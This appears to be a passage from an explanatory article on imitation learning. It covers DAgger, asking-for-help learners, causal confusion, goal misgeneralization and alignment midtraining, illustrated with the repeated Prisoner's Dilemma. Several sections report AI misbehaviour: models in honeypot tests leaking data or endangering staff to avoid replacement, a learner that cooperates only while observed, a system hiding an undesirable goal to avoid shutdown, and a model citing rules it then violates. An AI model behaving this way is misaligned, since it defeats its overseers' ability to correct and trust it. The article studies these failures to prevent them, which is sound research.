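| HotpotQA | 2 turns | 1.55 | 0.50 | 20% |
| OpenThoughts-TB-Dev | 3 turns | 7.65 | 5.43 | 83% |
| ALFWorld | To the end of the task | 3.96 | 1.12 | 5% |

The gain over the best clone on ALFWorld is small and could be due to chance. On HotpotQA and OpenThoughts-TB-Dev, letting the teacher continue to the end brought no clear benefit over stopping after two or three turns. Stopping after one turn was worse, and on OpenThoughts-TB-Dev it scored 7.76 points lower than stopping after three. One turn may be too short to show how to recover, while in a long takeover the teacher mostly acts in states that its own good moves created.

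The teacher can also continue only the attempts that the student failed, which cut the teacher's cost by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld. With takeovers of a suitable length, accuracy was about as high as when the teacher continued every attempt. On HotpotQA, dropping everything after the third turn of these takeovers removed only 1.6% of the training text but raised accuracy by 0.34 points. Ye and colleagues suspect that long takeovers often show a teacher struggling, which makes them poor examples to copy.

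Short takeovers also needed less computing than the alternatives. In a separate ALFWorld test, they raised the success rate in unfamiliar households from 71.5% to 77.2% after 0.67 hours on one processor. On-policy distillation never exceeded 72.9%, even after 9.9 hours. On HotpotQA, reinforcement learning needed four to six times as much computing as single-turn takeovers to reach the same accuracy.

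### Learning to make amends

Suppose the cloned learner plays tit-for-tat but defects by mistake in 1% of rounds, and its partner also plays tit-for-tat. In 1,000 ten-round matches, about 86 will include a mistake before the final round. If the mistake comes in round 4, the partner punishes it in round 5. The demonstrator's answer for that round is to cooperate, which the learner also does. In round 6, the learner retaliates against the punishment. The demonstrator would cooperate again, because the partner was entitled to punish the mistake and the learner has already regained its good standing. None of the original recordings showed anyone cooperating with a partner who had just defected.

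A learner that picked up this lesson would stop retaliating. In 100-round matches with the same partner, the pair's average loss would fall from 75 points to 4, even if the learner still slipped in 1% of rounds.

But the demonstrator cooperates in all of these states, because this partner defects only to punish the learner. The enlarged data set therefore still fits a player who always cooperates. Of the 16 rules based on standing, eight fitted the original recordings, and four of those also fit the new answers. Two of those four would never retaliate against a partner who always defects. DAgger has added examples of what to do after the learner's own slips, but none of how to respond to an undeserved defection.

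Training with the unforgiving partner would provide that lesson. If the learner slips in round 1, the demonstrator would tell it to cooperate in rounds 2 and 3 and defect from round 4 on, because by then the partner has kept punishing the learner even after it cooperated again. But even a learner that follows these answers perfectly cannot get the partner to cooperate again, so its only protection is to avoid the first slip. With this partner, $u$ grows with the length of the match, so DAgger's guarantee again allows a loss that grows with the square of that length.

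Designers can add more kinds of partners to the training matches, and DAgger will record what the expert would do after the histories those partners produce. It won't record what the expert would do with partners or payoffs that never appear in training.

### Good answers and real mistakes

Contrite tit-for-tat specifies a move for every possible history, but people have no such rule. Someone who has never humiliated a friend may not know what they would say the next morning if they did, and what they tell a researcher may differ from what they would do. An expert who behaves perfectly in the recordings can also give bad advice about mistakes, as a plain tit-for-tat player would after a slip.

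Language models may be unreliable teachers in the states a student reaches through its own mistakes. Menon and colleagues found that several models failed to return to the original goal when they took over from an agent that had drifted away from it. If a teacher has this weakness, the student's earlier mistakes can distort the teacher's answers too, and the student will learn from those answers.

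An automatic test can filter out some poor corrections. In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small student model to write programs that test computer-chip designs. They had a teacher model revise the student's worst drafts, and kept a revision only if a simulator showed that it tested more of the design. Later in training, the student also learned from its own successful revisions. Its final pass rate was 69.2%, about five points above its teacher's. A simulator can't score an apology this way, so the quality of corrections that teach kindness depends much more on the expert's judgement.

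The learner also has to make mistakes before anyone can correct them. A kart that falls off a track in a video game does no harm, but a chatbot that learned to apologise this way would first have to offend people. Its designers could let it practise on simulated users instead, but it would then learn what works on them, and they may forgive more easily than people do.

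## Can the learner ask for help before it does harm?

A learner that offends a simulated user can start again with a new one, but a real friend may not come back. When a mistake can't be undone, as with the unforgiving partner, DAgger's corrections come too late, so the learner needs to ask for help before it acts.

There would be little point in training a learner that asked for help before every move, so the difficulty is deciding when a question is worth asking.

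### Acting only where the models agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner for a world that never resets. They give the example of a sales representative who emails potential clients, since nobody can restart a relationship with a client. The learner has a list of policies that the demonstrator might be following. Each of these *models* has a weight, which measures how plausible it is. At every step, the learner does the following:

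1. It picks out the credible models. A model is credible if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
2. It finds the lowest probability that any credible model gives to each action, and takes the action with that probability.
3. If these probabilities add up to less than 100%, it uses the rest to ask the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.
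4. After an answer, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to the demonstrator's choice, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The learner's own choices leave the weights unchanged.

Suppose there are only two models. Model A cooperates 90% of the time and model B 60%. They start with equal weights, and $\alpha$ is 5%. After the demonstrator has answered "cooperate" twice, A has 69% of the weight and B has 31%, so both are credible.

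| | Cooperate | Defect | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | – |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | – |
| Learner's own choice (the lower of the two) | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Result including the answers, if A is right | 87% | 13% | – |
| Result including the answers, if B is right | 78% | 22% | – |

A learner that used a weighted average of the two models would defect 19% of the time, nearly twice as often as the demonstrator if A is right. The cautious learner defects 13% of the time, including 3 percentage points where the demonstrator made the choice.

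If the demonstrator's first eight answers are all "cooperate", B's weight falls below 5% and the learner drops B. With only one credible model left, there is no disagreement, so the learner never asks again and will not discover its mistake if B was right.

### Rare questions and unlikely events

Let $\theta_t$ be the probability that the learner asks at step $t$, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions, and $w$ the true model's weight at the start. Cohen and colleagues prove that

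$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right]\le\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The sum is finite even over unlimited time, so the probability of asking must shrink towards zero. The total number of questions may still grow for ever, but more and more slowly.

They also prove that the true model stays credible throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, which is 90% in the example. While it is credible, the learner never gives an action more probability on its own than the demonstrator would. Adding the demonstrator's answers gives

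$$\pi_{\text{learner}}(a)\le(1+\theta_t)\,\pi_{\text{demonstrator}}(a).$$

The 13% in the table is this limit. The excess can build up over many steps, but it shrinks as questions become rarer. Cohen and colleagues use this inequality to bound the probability of any event, such as losing a client. As long as the true model stays credible, an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the learner in charge.

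These bounds are very loose. With the two models above, the limit on the sum is 960,000, so the theorem would allow the learner to ask at each of the first 960,000 steps. In a ten-round match, the bound on an event's probability falls below 100% only if the demonstrator would have caused the event with probability below about $10^{-199}$. The inequality is far more useful for things the demonstrator never does, because $1+\theta_t$ times zero is zero.

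A simulation gave much better results than the bounds suggest. In it, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom leaves for good once the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The learner considered about half a million models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 questions per run on average and lost no clients. Three-eighths of the steps required a recommendation, and the learner asked for help on roughly 4% of those.

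The method also suits the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After the recordings of mutual cooperation, eight of the 16 rules based on standing remain, with equal weights. Suppose the new partner always defects. In round 1 all eight rules prescribe cooperation, so the learner cooperates without asking. In round 2 four prescribe defection and four prescribe cooperation. The lowest probability that any remaining rule gives each move is therefore zero, and the learner is certain to ask. The demonstrator defects, which eliminates the four rules that prescribed cooperation, and the learner plays the other eight rounds alone. It earns 9 points, as the demonstrator would, and asks only one question.

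The same idea could restrain a system that learns from rewards. Developers often penalise such a system for departing from a model of human behaviour. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) propose using a cautious imitator as that model, which would change the principle in their title to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

### What the guarantee requires

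The list of models has to include the true demonstrator. The simulation's list did so by design, but any list a programmer writes is unlikely to include a person's exact way of behaving. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open what happens when the list contains only a good approximation.

The designer also has to set $\alpha$ well below $w$, the true model's starting weight, which is usually unknown. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the learner less likely to drop the true model but leads to more questions. Since $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $w$, the limit on the number of questions grows roughly with the fourth power of $1/w$. Starting with a run of demonstrations can help by removing many wrong models before the learner acts.

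The demonstrator has to be available whenever the learner asks, and the result about unlikely events also requires an action to have the same effect whoever chose it. People may react differently depending on who chose the action. For example, an apology to a friend can lose some of its value if the friend finds out that someone else had to supply it.

Another obstacle is the amount of computation required, because the learner has to keep weights for all its models and consult every credible one at each step. Cohen and colleagues show that this is possible in principle if the models are all programs that run in linear time, but the number of candidate programs roughly doubles with each extra bit of length. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the same concern in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post introducing the work. He expected efficient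 learning algorithms to run one model most of the time, as a neural network does, so running many would take much more computation.

Christiano also described a case that requires very many questions. Suppose there are 1,000 models, one of them right, and 1,000 risky decisions. In one decision, all 999 wrong models give the same disastrous action. In each of the others, every model but one gives the right action. The learner cannot tell which kind of decision it faces, so it has to ask every time. Cohen thought this pattern far-fetched, because many wrong models would usually be wrong on the same decision. If each answer removed half the models, ten answers would be enough to find the right one.

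### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A learner can avoid keeping a list of weighted models if it asks whenever its situation is unlike those it has asked about before. Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has built a research programme around this idea. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume what they call *local generalization*. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\pi^m$ be the demonstrator's policy. Then, for some constant $L$,

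$$\left|\mu\big(s,\pi^m(s)\big)-\mu\big(s,\pi^m(s')\big)\right|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

In other words, what the demonstrator did in a similar situation $s'$ is nearly as safe as what it would do now.

This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the demonstrator would never cause one. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk. Learning which action is safe in one section doesn't help the learner work out which is safe in another.

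With $L=1$ and 10,000 sections, the risky action causes a catastrophe about one time in 40,000. A learner that faces a million decisions and can ask 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and would avoid catastrophe in about one attempt in 77,000.

Asking for help works better if the demonstrator's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn by standard methods. The learner can then follow such a method most of the time. Before acting, it checks whether the demonstrator has already taken the proposed action in a similar enough situation, and asks for help if not. Plaut and colleagues prove that as the number of decisions grows, both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of decisions on which the learner asks for help approach zero.

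*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards. Its example is a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to "Heaven" for ever and the other to "Hell". The learner cannot safely find out which is which by trial and error, but it can by asking one question. The paper's learner eventually earns nearly as much reward per step as the demonstrator while asking less and less often, even though the environment never resets.

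The number of questions can still be very large, of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 534,000 with ten. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of similarity, and its designers say it is not ready for practical use.

Similarity is especially hard to measure in social situations. Two four-round histories may differ only in who defected in round 4, yet contrite tit-for-tat makes amends after one and retaliates after the other. A measure based on the number of matching moves would rate the histories as very similar, so the learner could apply the wrong lesson without asking for help.

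### Asking after the mistake

A learner can become uncertain too late to prevent harm by asking for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps to reach a coin (*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, 2024). The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training but could be anywhere in the test, and the agent often ran past it to the right-hand wall. The agent learned from rewards instead of demonstrations, but its training left a similar ambiguity, because running to the wall and fetching the coin always led to the same place.

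Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask an expert for its next move whenever its action probabilities suggested uncertainty. Help improved the agent's score, but the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better. Asking when a detector found something unusual in the agent's internal representation of the screen did only about as well as asking at random.

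Trinh and colleagues trained two rules for asking on the test levels themselves, to see what a good rule could achieve. Under the rule that used the screen as input, the agent asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Under the rule that used only the agent's internal representation, it asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. The researchers concluded that the agent's internal state probably did not represent the coin at all, in which case the agent could hardly be unsure about it.

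Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports a 2026 follow-up by Pavel Czempin and colleagues, in which the expert took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Two simple methods worked best. The agent either asked when its most likely action had a low probability, or asked with a fixed probability at each step. More elaborate detectors did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to ask. Asking with a fixed probability worked well only because the agent could reach the wrong place without doing harm and still have time to get help.

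Results for language models are somewhat more encouraging. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 of them on multiple-choice questions. In models tuned for chat, answers with higher stated probabilities were more likely to be right, although answers with a stated probability of 90% were not right 90% of the time.

In another project, Plaut and colleagues told 12 models to abandon a task if they could not rule out harm or needed more information. Over 144 simulated tasks, average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Telling the models only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. Plaut acknowledges that the test does not separate the effect of being able to quit from the effect of a general reminder to be careful.

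### When the learner sees no reason to ask

The hardest case for all these methods is *confident error*, in which the learner is wrong but has no reason to ask for help. Suppose the payoff for betraying a cooperative partner rises from 4 points to 40. All 16 rules based on standing ignore payoffs, so the eight that fit the recordings still all prescribe cooperation, and the learner doesn't ask. The demonstrator might behave differently at the higher payoff, but none of the learner's rules allow for that.

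The designer could add models in which the demonstrator's behaviour depends on payoffs. The learner would then ask for help when the payoffs changed. But the recordings also fit models in which the demonstrator's behaviour depends on the partner's name or the day of the week, and a learner that considered all of these would hardly ever act alone. So the designer has to judge in advance which differences might matter to a kind person. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues more broadly that imitating humans is unlikely to cause human extinction, but a guarantee from the cautious imitator still depends on this judgement.

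Unfamiliarity is also a poor warning sign for a language model in a quarrel, because its pretraining text contains many quarrels. The model may predict the next hostile line with high confidence, which would not trigger a request for what a considerate person would write.

Even a learner that knows it is unsure may have no safe way to wait. Liaw and Plaut proved that a learner without a demonstrator can explore cautiously if it has a harmless fallback action and rewards change gradually from one situation to the next. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no harmless fallback, because the only alternative to cooperating is defecting. Staying silent can also do harm, for example when a friend has just asked for comfort.

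Asking the demonstrator for help at random offers some protection against confident error because it doesn't depend on the learner being uncertain. If a chatbot had become cold towards its users, checking a random one in 20 of its messages with the demonstrator would have about a 95% chance of exposing the habit within 60 messages, but it would miss a single act of betrayal 95% of the time.

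## Can a learner match every example and still have learned the wrong thing?

Nothing prompts a learner to ask for help when all the rules it is considering prescribe the same action. Those rules can still disagree in situations the examples don't cover. A learner that settles on the wrong rule may copy every example perfectly, so its score on those examples will not reveal the mistake.

### Four players who look the same

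The recordings of mutual cooperation fit all four rules in the table, but the demonstrator follows only one, contrite tit-for-tat. Someone is watching the match in every row except the last.

| Situation | Always cooperates | Tit-for-tat | Contrite tit-for-tat | Cooperates only while observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner always defects (round 2 on) | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
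| Partner has just punished the player's own slip | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Last round with a friendly partner | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Friendly partner, nobody watching | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

Each of the other three rules differs from the demonstrator's in at least one row, and the long feuds between tit-for-tat players show how much harm one such difference can do.

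Both players cooperate in round 10, the last round, of every recorded match. This rules out a player who defects at the end, when the partner can no longer retaliate. The first nine rounds alone would have fitted that player too.

Cooperating only while observed is the hardest rule to exclude. A learner can follow it only if its state includes some sign of being observed, such as a camera's red light. A designer could cover the light in some recorded matches, but the learner might then rely on a different sign. Recording a match also means observing it, so the examples can't include an unobserved match.

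More recordings of the same kind do not help, for a reason that a short calculation makes clear. Suppose a learner compares two rules, $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, by how well they predict the demonstrator. After $M$ recorded choices, the odds between them are

$$\frac{P(\pi_A\mid \text{recordings})}{P(\pi_B\mid \text{recordings})}=\frac{P(\pi_A)}{P(\pi_B)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\pi_A(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_B(a_i\mid s_i)}.$$

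If both rules prescribe the recorded action, the fraction for that choice is 1. Even a million such choices leave the odds unchanged, so which rule the learner favours depends on its *prior*, its leaning before it saw any recordings. But a single recorded choice that one of the rules forbids eliminates that rule.

Neural networks don't calculate these odds, but the same ambiguity arises when different settings of their weights fit the training data equally well. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that which rule the network learns then depends on chance and on *inductive biases*, the tendency of a network and its training method to produce some kinds of rule more readily than others.

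One example is an assistant that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. Alice once paid 7 units for a non-stop night flight when there were one-stop flights at 4 and 8, and paid 8 for another when there were one-stop flights at 5 and 7. She mainly wants to avoid stops, but would also rather pay less and fly by day. The assistant concludes that she dislikes stops and likes expensive night flights, which explains both bookings just as well. Given a choice between a cheap day flight and an expensive night flight, both non-stop, it will pick the night flight.

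### Relying on the wrong cue

Many cars have a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A learner that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, even though braking causes the light to come on. This is *causal confusion*, in which a learner relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. The example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019).

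Suppose the driver brakes once every 400 video frames, for 20 frames, and the light goes on and off one frame after the brake. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in only two of every 400 frames, or 0.5%. But a car that follows this rule will never start braking on its own, because the light comes on only after braking has started.

To test for this effect, de Haan and colleagues gave some learners the previous action as an extra input in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. All the learners predicted the expert's choices in held-back recordings almost perfectly. The scores of learners without the extra input approached the expert's as the number of recordings grew, while learners with it needed many more recordings to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the learner with the extra input predicted the expert's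 choices more accurately than the one without it but played the game worse.

As further evidence, de Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues that had a similar result. Learners copied driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with or without a record of the car's past positions.

| | Without past positions | With past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-back driving (perplexity) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
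| Distance driven | 269 | 145 |
| Interventions | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Collisions | 3.4 | 6.5 |

The numbers of interventions and collisions varied widely, but all three measures of actual driving favour the learner that was worse at prediction.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls reliance on the previous action the *copycat problem*. The driver that brakes by mistake at a yellow light and then keeps braking has this problem. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a copycat would cooperate in round 1 and then repeat *its own* last move. It would match every recording of mutual cooperation, but when playing it would fail like the learner in Kääriäinen's example, which builds on its own previous answers. If it slipped in 1% of rounds, it would defect in about 29 rounds of a 100-round match on average, even if its partner always cooperated.

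One remedy is to find out by experiment which cues matter. De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could act on any chosen subset of the cues. They looked for the right subset by trying different ones and comparing their scores, or by asking the expert about states where the resulting policies disagreed most. On the two control tasks, trying subsets removed most of the harm within tens of episodes. DAgger also helped partially, but it took hundreds of expert answers on one of these tasks and tens of thousands on the other. In the Atari games, only trying subsets worked. De Haan and colleagues suggest that asking the expert failed there because agreement with the expert was a poor guide to the score.

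People can also point a learner to the right cue without answering questions. *GABRIL* (2025) describes a method that uses recordings of where people look to reduce causal confusion.

### Acting without the expert's knowledge

The expert's action may also depend on something the learner can't see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize, and in the recordings chooses each box half the time and always wins.

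A learner that doesn't know where the prize is can match these frequencies by choosing at random. It will then be certain that it has won, because everyone who opened that box in the recordings got the prize, but its real chance is 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake *self-delusion*. The learner treats its own guess as evidence of where the prize is, as if the guess had been made by an expert who knew.

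In a longer task, self-delusion can lock a learner into a bad choice. Ortega and colleagues considered a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The next table shows how one pull should change the learner's odds that the arm it pulled is the best rather than any one of the others, and how those odds change if the learner treats its own choice as the expert's.

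| What counts as evidence | After a payout | After no payout |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome only | Odds triple | Odds fall to a third |
| The outcome and the learner's own choice | Odds rise 18-fold | Odds double |

A deluded learner therefore becomes more confident in an arm even when that arm loses. Ortega and colleagues ran each kind of learner three times for 20 rounds. In the last ten rounds, the deluded learners pulled the best arm 0, 10 and 0 times, and the others pulled it 9, 8 and 8 times. Three runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains why two of the deluded learners kept pulling worse arms.

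A language model can make the same mistake with its own words. Suppose a considerate person opens a message with condolences because they know the recipient's mother has died. A model that learned from such messages may occasionally open with condolences at random. It then continues from that opening, and because condolences normally mean that someone has died, it may write about a death that never happened.

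Ortega and colleagues stress that this is not due to a shortage of data. Even if the recordings contained every possible sequence of events, the choices in them would still come from someone who knew more than the learner. Their solution resembles DAgger and uses an expert who knows the hidden fact. The learner's own actions stay in the history while it trains on the expert's answers, so it learns not to treat its own actions as evidence about that fact.

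The two methods have different purposes. DAgger becomes less useful as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, whereas self-delusion can affect even a learner that predicts perfectly. But self-delusion matters little if the learner's observations soon reveal what the expert knew. For example, a chatbot that first asked how the recipient was doing would usually find out whether condolences were appropriate.

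### Following the guide

An agent can also learn to follow a demonstrator instead of learning what made the demonstrator worth following. Shah and colleagues found this in an agent trained by reinforcement learning, not behavioural cloning. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape in an order it didn't know at first. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a second player, controlled by a program, often visited the spheres in the right order. The agent wasn't rewarded for following this player, but following was an easy way to earn the reward for correct visits.

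In the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the guide with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still moved skilfully around obstacles, but it followed the guide from one wrong sphere to the next and scored far below an agent that moved at random. It could see its rewards, so it had enough information to notice the problem. When the researchers turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which hurt its score much less.

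This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a learner receives correct feedback but competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. "Visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the guide" led to the same behaviour as long as the guide was good. Similarly, an AI system that copies a kind person could have learned either to be kind or to behave like whoever is in front of it. If it learned the second, it may be cruel among cruel people.

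Shah and colleagues also describe a more worrying possibility, in which an AI system with an undesirable goal knows that its developers would shut it down if it behaved badly. Like the player who cooperates only while observed, it would behave just as a well-intentioned system would throughout training. They do not estimate how likely training is to produce such a system. They acknowledge that they designed many of their other examples to show goal misgeneralization, so those examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

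### Giving the reasons before the examples

If the prior determines which rule a learner adopts when several fit the examples equally well, a designer can try to change the prior. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tried this with language models. A *Model Spec* is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. After pretraining, they trained models on varied synthetic documents that discussed a spec and the reasons behind it, then fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour.

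Li and colleagues first tested the idea on chats that expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordability, because they favour American things, or simply because of their taste in cheese. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about the first spec and another on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

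The two models generalised differently from the same examples. The one trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper items in areas the chats did not cover, such as art, transport and fashion. The other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed these values less strongly.

A second experiment tested for *agentic misalignment*, in which an AI agent does something unethical to protect itself or its goals. It used *honeypot evaluations*, scenarios that tempt a model to act unethically to see whether it will. The model manages a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. Each fine-tuning example was a conversation with one question and one answer. The table shows how often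 two models behaved unethically.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Reading the documents first also reduced the number of examples the models needed to reach a given result. Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer if the examples contained no written reasoning and 10 times fewer if they did. But when Qwen3-32B trained on up to 80,000 examples with reasoning, it did about as well without the documents, taking almost no unethical actions either way.

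The tests were very different from the example conversations, but the documents directly discussed the temptation that the tests posed. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to accept being replaced. The experiment therefore shows that an explanation can help a model carry a value from simple chats to complex tasks, but not that a model can work out for itself how to resist a temptation that neither the documents nor the examples discuss.

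Li and colleagues also compared three specs with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third added many more detailed rules, making it as long as the second. Both longer specs reduced unethical behaviour and made the models less likely to twist a safety rule into an excuse for causing harm. Qwen2.5 twisted rules this way 20% of the time with the plain rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

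### When examples contradict the reasons

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships. One set of documents described dispatchers who followed a charter based on fairness, and another described dispatchers who maximised profit. In all 8,192 fine-tuning examples, following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice of crew.

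In tests where the charter and profit conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one that had read about profit chose the profitable crew 92% of the time. This agrees with the cheese experiment. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the other motive, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the profitable crew only 46% of the time.

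This is less surprising given the formula for the odds, because the 8,028 ambiguous examples favour neither motive and the other 164 are the only direct evidence of what the demonstrator wants. A prior is most useful where the examples give no evidence, and a learner should give it up where they do give evidence. But real collections of examples contain mistakes, and a small share of unkind replies could outweigh a large number of documents about kindness.

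The model that had switched to choosing by profit could still report what the charter said, and it endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Some models that reasoned before acting quoted the charter and then chose the profitable crew. Asking a model for its reasons therefore may not show which rule it acts on.

Documents also only partly replaced examples. In another test, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, and the model had to learn the other two from the documents. It followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not given documents about the charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of these two clauses with general descriptions.

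Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models, with two values each. They measured whether the documents made more difference to a model that had trained on the cheese chats than to one that had not. The effect was clear in six of the 12 cases, marginal in one and not clear in the other five, but they ran each case only once. The results on agentic misalignment replicated better. The models that Li and colleagues had released showed misalignment rates of 3% and 11% when retested, close to the original 5% and 7%. With 2% of the examples reversed, Baines and colleagues' own version of Qwen2.5 behaved unethically 31% of the time, compared with 65% for a model that had not read the documents.

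OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports weaker results for a different kind of document, such as stories and news articles about AI systems that choose to behave well. These had some effect on similar multiple-choice questions, but almost none on tests of agents after the model had been trained in reasoning. But the model received no examples of good conduct afterwards, so the experiment did not test whether documents help a model interpret such examples.

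### Telling the rules apart

To rule out a wrong lesson, a designer needs situations where it and the right lesson lead to different behaviour. A few can be enough. In the game CoinRun, an agent learned to run to the right-hand wall instead of fetching the coin. Shah and colleagues found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agent look for them anywhere.

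Longer episodes can provide this variety too. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a world with monsters, where shields gave protection. Agents trained for 25 steps at a time almost always had monsters around them. In longer tests, they kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained for 100 steps had experienced the period after the monsters were defeated, and they went back to collecting apples.

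Designers can also vary how a recording begins. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use changes in the starting state to identify cues that don't affect the expert's actions, without asking the expert anything. In the repeated game, this would mean starting some matches from a history that already contains a slip.

Asking the demonstrator well-chosen questions works even faster. The eight rules based on standing that fit the recordings differ only in what they prescribe when the player, the partner or both are in bad standing, so three questions, one about each case, would identify contrite tit-for-tat.

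A demonstrator who explains their choices can cover situations that are hard to stage. They can say "I cooperated because neither of us had done anything wrong" to teach the learner what to pay attention to, and "I would accept a punishment I deserved" to teach it what to do after a slip. Baines and colleagues cite a similar finding from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, that examples that explain a good response work better than ones that only show it. The designer still has to check that the learner acts on the reasons, preferably in situations where those reasons conflict with an easier rule.

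All these methods depend on someone thinking of the right difference. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables whenever its user, Alice, wanted to see friends. Nobody would have thought to include a pandemic in the training examples, so the assistant might keep booking restaurants after Alice started to prefer video calls.

### When the prior is right

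A learner can still pick the intended rule without such help if its training method favours that rule over the others that fit the examples. A preference for simple rules would favour always cooperating over contrite tit-for-tat, because always cooperating doesn't require tracking anyone's standing. That would suit a designer who wanted unconditional cooperation, but not one who wanted a player that retaliates against cheats.

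A language model's prior comes largely from pretraining text, so it may favour the intended rule when that rule resembles human behaviour common in that text. People who are patient in one conversation are often patient in the next, so a model trained on text about many people may treat examples of patience as signs of a patient character. The documents in Li and colleagues' experiments strengthened one such interpretation.

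The same prior can be right in one new situation and wrong in another. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example conversations about sums with exactly two unknown numbers. In each, the computer asked the user for both numbers and then gave the answer. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when a sum had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked the user, "What's 6?"

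## Do copied cooperators stay cooperative with new partners and in new games?

Games can help show which rule a learner has picked up, because a researcher can change the partner, the setting or the payoffs and measure how the learner responds. A player may let a new partner down because it doesn't know how to work with that partner, or because it knows how but prefers its own gain. Most direct tests of copied cooperation measure skill at coordinating. Fewer measure willingness to cooperate when doing so lowers the player's own payoff, which matters more to a designer who wants a kind AI system.

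### Cooking with a stranger

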